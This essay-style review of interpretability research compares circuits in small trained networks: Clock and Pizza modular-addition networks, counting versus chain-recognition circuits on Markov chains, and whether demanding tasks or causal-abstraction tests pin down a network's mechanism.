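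In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at groups of neurons in the MLP layer just after attention. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the points formed the filled disc produced by averaging positions on a circle. The Clock network therefore had the pattern that was supposed to identify the Pizza. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

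That is strong evidence that the networks are more alike than they first appeared, but I don't think it fully settles whether they use the same algorithm.

The match concerns variance in one layer, and the comparison of easy and hard features showed that small amounts of variance can matter. A single shared algorithm would also have to account for the two networks behaving differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle. The dispute may partly be about how coarse a description of an algorithm should be. Both networks fit the description "combine several circles to single out one answer", but they may not both fit a more detailed description of how each circle combines its two inputs.

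### Recognising a process or counting from scratch

In modular addition, the procedure a network learned depended on its architecture. The procedure can also depend on the training data, even when the architecture and the kind of problem stay the same. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains like those Yan and colleagues used, but with ten symbols and anywhere from a few chains to many thousands. Each chain has its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next symbol.

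Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A C A. One strategy is to count what has followed A. This was B twice and C once, so B gets a probability of 2/3. The strategy works on any chain, including new ones, but it needs a fairly long sequence to be accurate. The other strategy is to recognise which training chain the sequence comes from and look up that chain's stored probabilities. This needs less context, but fails on a chain the network hasn't stored.

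Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each strategy by replacing one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. The counting circuit is a version of what researchers call an induction head:

1. The first attention layer copies each symbol into the position after it, so every position holds its own symbol and the one before.
2. The second attention layer finds the earlier positions whose previous symbol matches the current one.
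3. It averages the symbols at those positions, which gives the proportions for the prediction.

The recognition circuit begins in the same way but then does something quite different:

1. The first attention layer again brings neighbouring symbols together.
2. The first MLP block turns each pair into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without looking for matches. The average is a task vector that identifies the chain.
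4. The second MLP block combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities.

The MLP block in step 2 is essential. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one part for the first symbol and another for the second, the average would show only how common each symbol was. A long run of ABAB… and a long run of AABBAABB… would look the same, even though B follows every A in the first run and only half the As in the second.

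To test this account, Gibson and colleagues patched the averaged vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. Linear probes also recovered the probability of each chain from the vectors better than they recovered the transition counts, which fits the Bayesian mixing that Yan and colleagues described.

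The number of training chains largely determined which circuit the network ended up with:

| Chains in training | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To recognise the training chains |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | To count first, and later to recognise the training chains |
| More than about 7,000 | To count, however long training lasts |

The lower boundary depends on whether the counting circuit forms before the network memorises the chains. The circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled the boundary by slowing down learning in the counting circuit. They raised it about tenfold by making memorising easier, which they did by giving the network information about which chain each sequence came from. At 94 chains, some networks developed the counting circuit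 and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

The upper boundary seems to reflect capacity, since the network can store and retrieve only so many chains. The figure of 7,000 chains is an estimate extrapolated from how long the counting phase lasts, not an observed point at which recognition became impossible. A second extrapolation gives about 5,000.

These results show why it is hard to infer a mechanism from a list of tasks. In the middle range, the same network trained on the same chains has one mechanism early on and another later. Both mechanisms predict well on long sequences from the training chains, so tests on known tasks would barely distinguish them. A test on a new chain would, because only the counting circuit can handle it. Here, the mechanism matters more for predicting unmeasured behaviour than the similarity of the known tasks.

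But tests on new chains don't always identify the mechanism either. Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced model that had the averaging step but could not form an induction head. When trained on enough chains, it handled new ones about as well as counting does, provided the task vector had roughly 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of symbols. The same thing happened in a full transformer when they forced the second attention layer to average uniformly. So two circuits can generalise equally well, and finding out which one a network has requires intervening on it. These results come from tiny networks and artificial sequences, and it is unclear how often large language models could solve a task in two such distinct ways.

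### How much a demanding task rules out

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued that tasks can reveal a lot about mechanism, though the examples so far might suggest otherwise. Their *contravariance principle* is that the harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two systems that both solve a hard problem are likely to resemble each other. Part of this is simple logic. The networks that can do both task A and task B are a subset of those that can do task A, so adding a requirement can shrink the set of candidates but can't enlarge it.

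Huh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to large models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that fewer representations are suitable for thousands of tasks than for ten, so models trained on enough tasks should develop similar internal representations.

On this view, modular addition is a weak counterexample because the task is easy and the networks had plenty of spare capacity, so a variety of solutions should be expected. The Markov chains are good evidence for the principle. Adding chains made the task more demanding, and beyond some number of chains, memorising became impossible. If the estimate of 100 dimensions carries over, the 64-dimensional residual stream in the original transformers was also too small for the averaging circuit to generalise fully. The task's demands and the network's limits would then together leave the induction head as the only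 solution.

A shrinking set of solutions is not enough for the argument, however, because a small set can still contain very different solutions, such as the averaging and counting circuits in a wider network. The argument also depends on training reaching the solutions that remain and on the network having little spare capacity. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem makes some of this precise, but only for networks without redundant units.

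### Several explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) and Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that several explanations of a single network can remain possible even when all its weights and activations are available.

Sutter and colleagues' argument is about causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from its variables to the network's activations. The algorithm counts as an explanation if it and the network always produce the same output when the researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network.

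A made-up example shows how two algorithms can pass the same test. Suppose a network computes whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, and its hidden layer only stores the bits, with all the computation happening afterwards. One proposed algorithm first works out whether exactly one of bits 1 and 2 is a one, then combines the result with bit 3. The map can recover this intermediate result from the hidden layer because the stored bits determine it. Flipping the stored bit 1 changes the intermediate result, and the output then changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. But an algorithm that starts with bits 2 and 3 also passes, even though the network hasn't combined any bits at this layer.

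The trick depends on a flexible map, because no single direction in the hidden layer represents "exactly one of these two bits". Allowing only linear maps would block the trick here. But this restriction assumes networks store their variables linearly, so a network that stored them nonlinearly would seem to have no algorithm.

In its strongest form, this position is that even complete access to a network doesn't determine its explanation without further assumptions about how networks represent things. The dispute over Clock and Pizza looks like a real example, since two groups examined the same trained weights and described different algorithms. The low overlap between circuits from different extraction methods may be another. However, explanations that all meet a weak criterion might not all meet a stricter one.

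The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The constraint argument is about how many kinds of network can solve a task, while the other is about how many descriptions fit one network. If training always produced identical weights, researchers could still disagree about which algorithm those weights implement. Conversely, each network could have only one correct explanation, but a different one from every other network. The positions do conflict over whether we can infer a network's mechanism from the fact that its task is demanding. The constraint argument would at most justify applying one network's explanation to another, and researchers would still have to establish the first explanation by other means.

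To test the constraint argument, researchers could train many networks of fixed size on increasingly demanding sets of tasks and check whether their mechanisms become more alike, as well as their activations. The Markov chains suit this test well because researchers can vary the number of chains and the width of the network separately, and can use patching to identify each network's circuit. If widening the network restored a variety of circuits at every level of difficulty, the constraint would come mostly from limited capacity, and large language models may not have that limit.

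The simplest control for competing explanations of one network is to fit each of them to an untrained network as well. An explanation that fits the untrained network equally well reflects the flexibility of the map. Explanations that pass should then predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find them. Keeping a single circle in the modular-addition networks was such a test, because the Pizza procedure predicts failure for numbers on opposite sides of the circle and the Clock procedure doesn't. In the three-bit example, a researcher could record the hidden layer and see that it holds each bit separately, which neither algorithm's intermediate result would suggest. If two explanations still gave the same predictions for every intervention and every new input, choosing between them wouldn't help predict what the model does.
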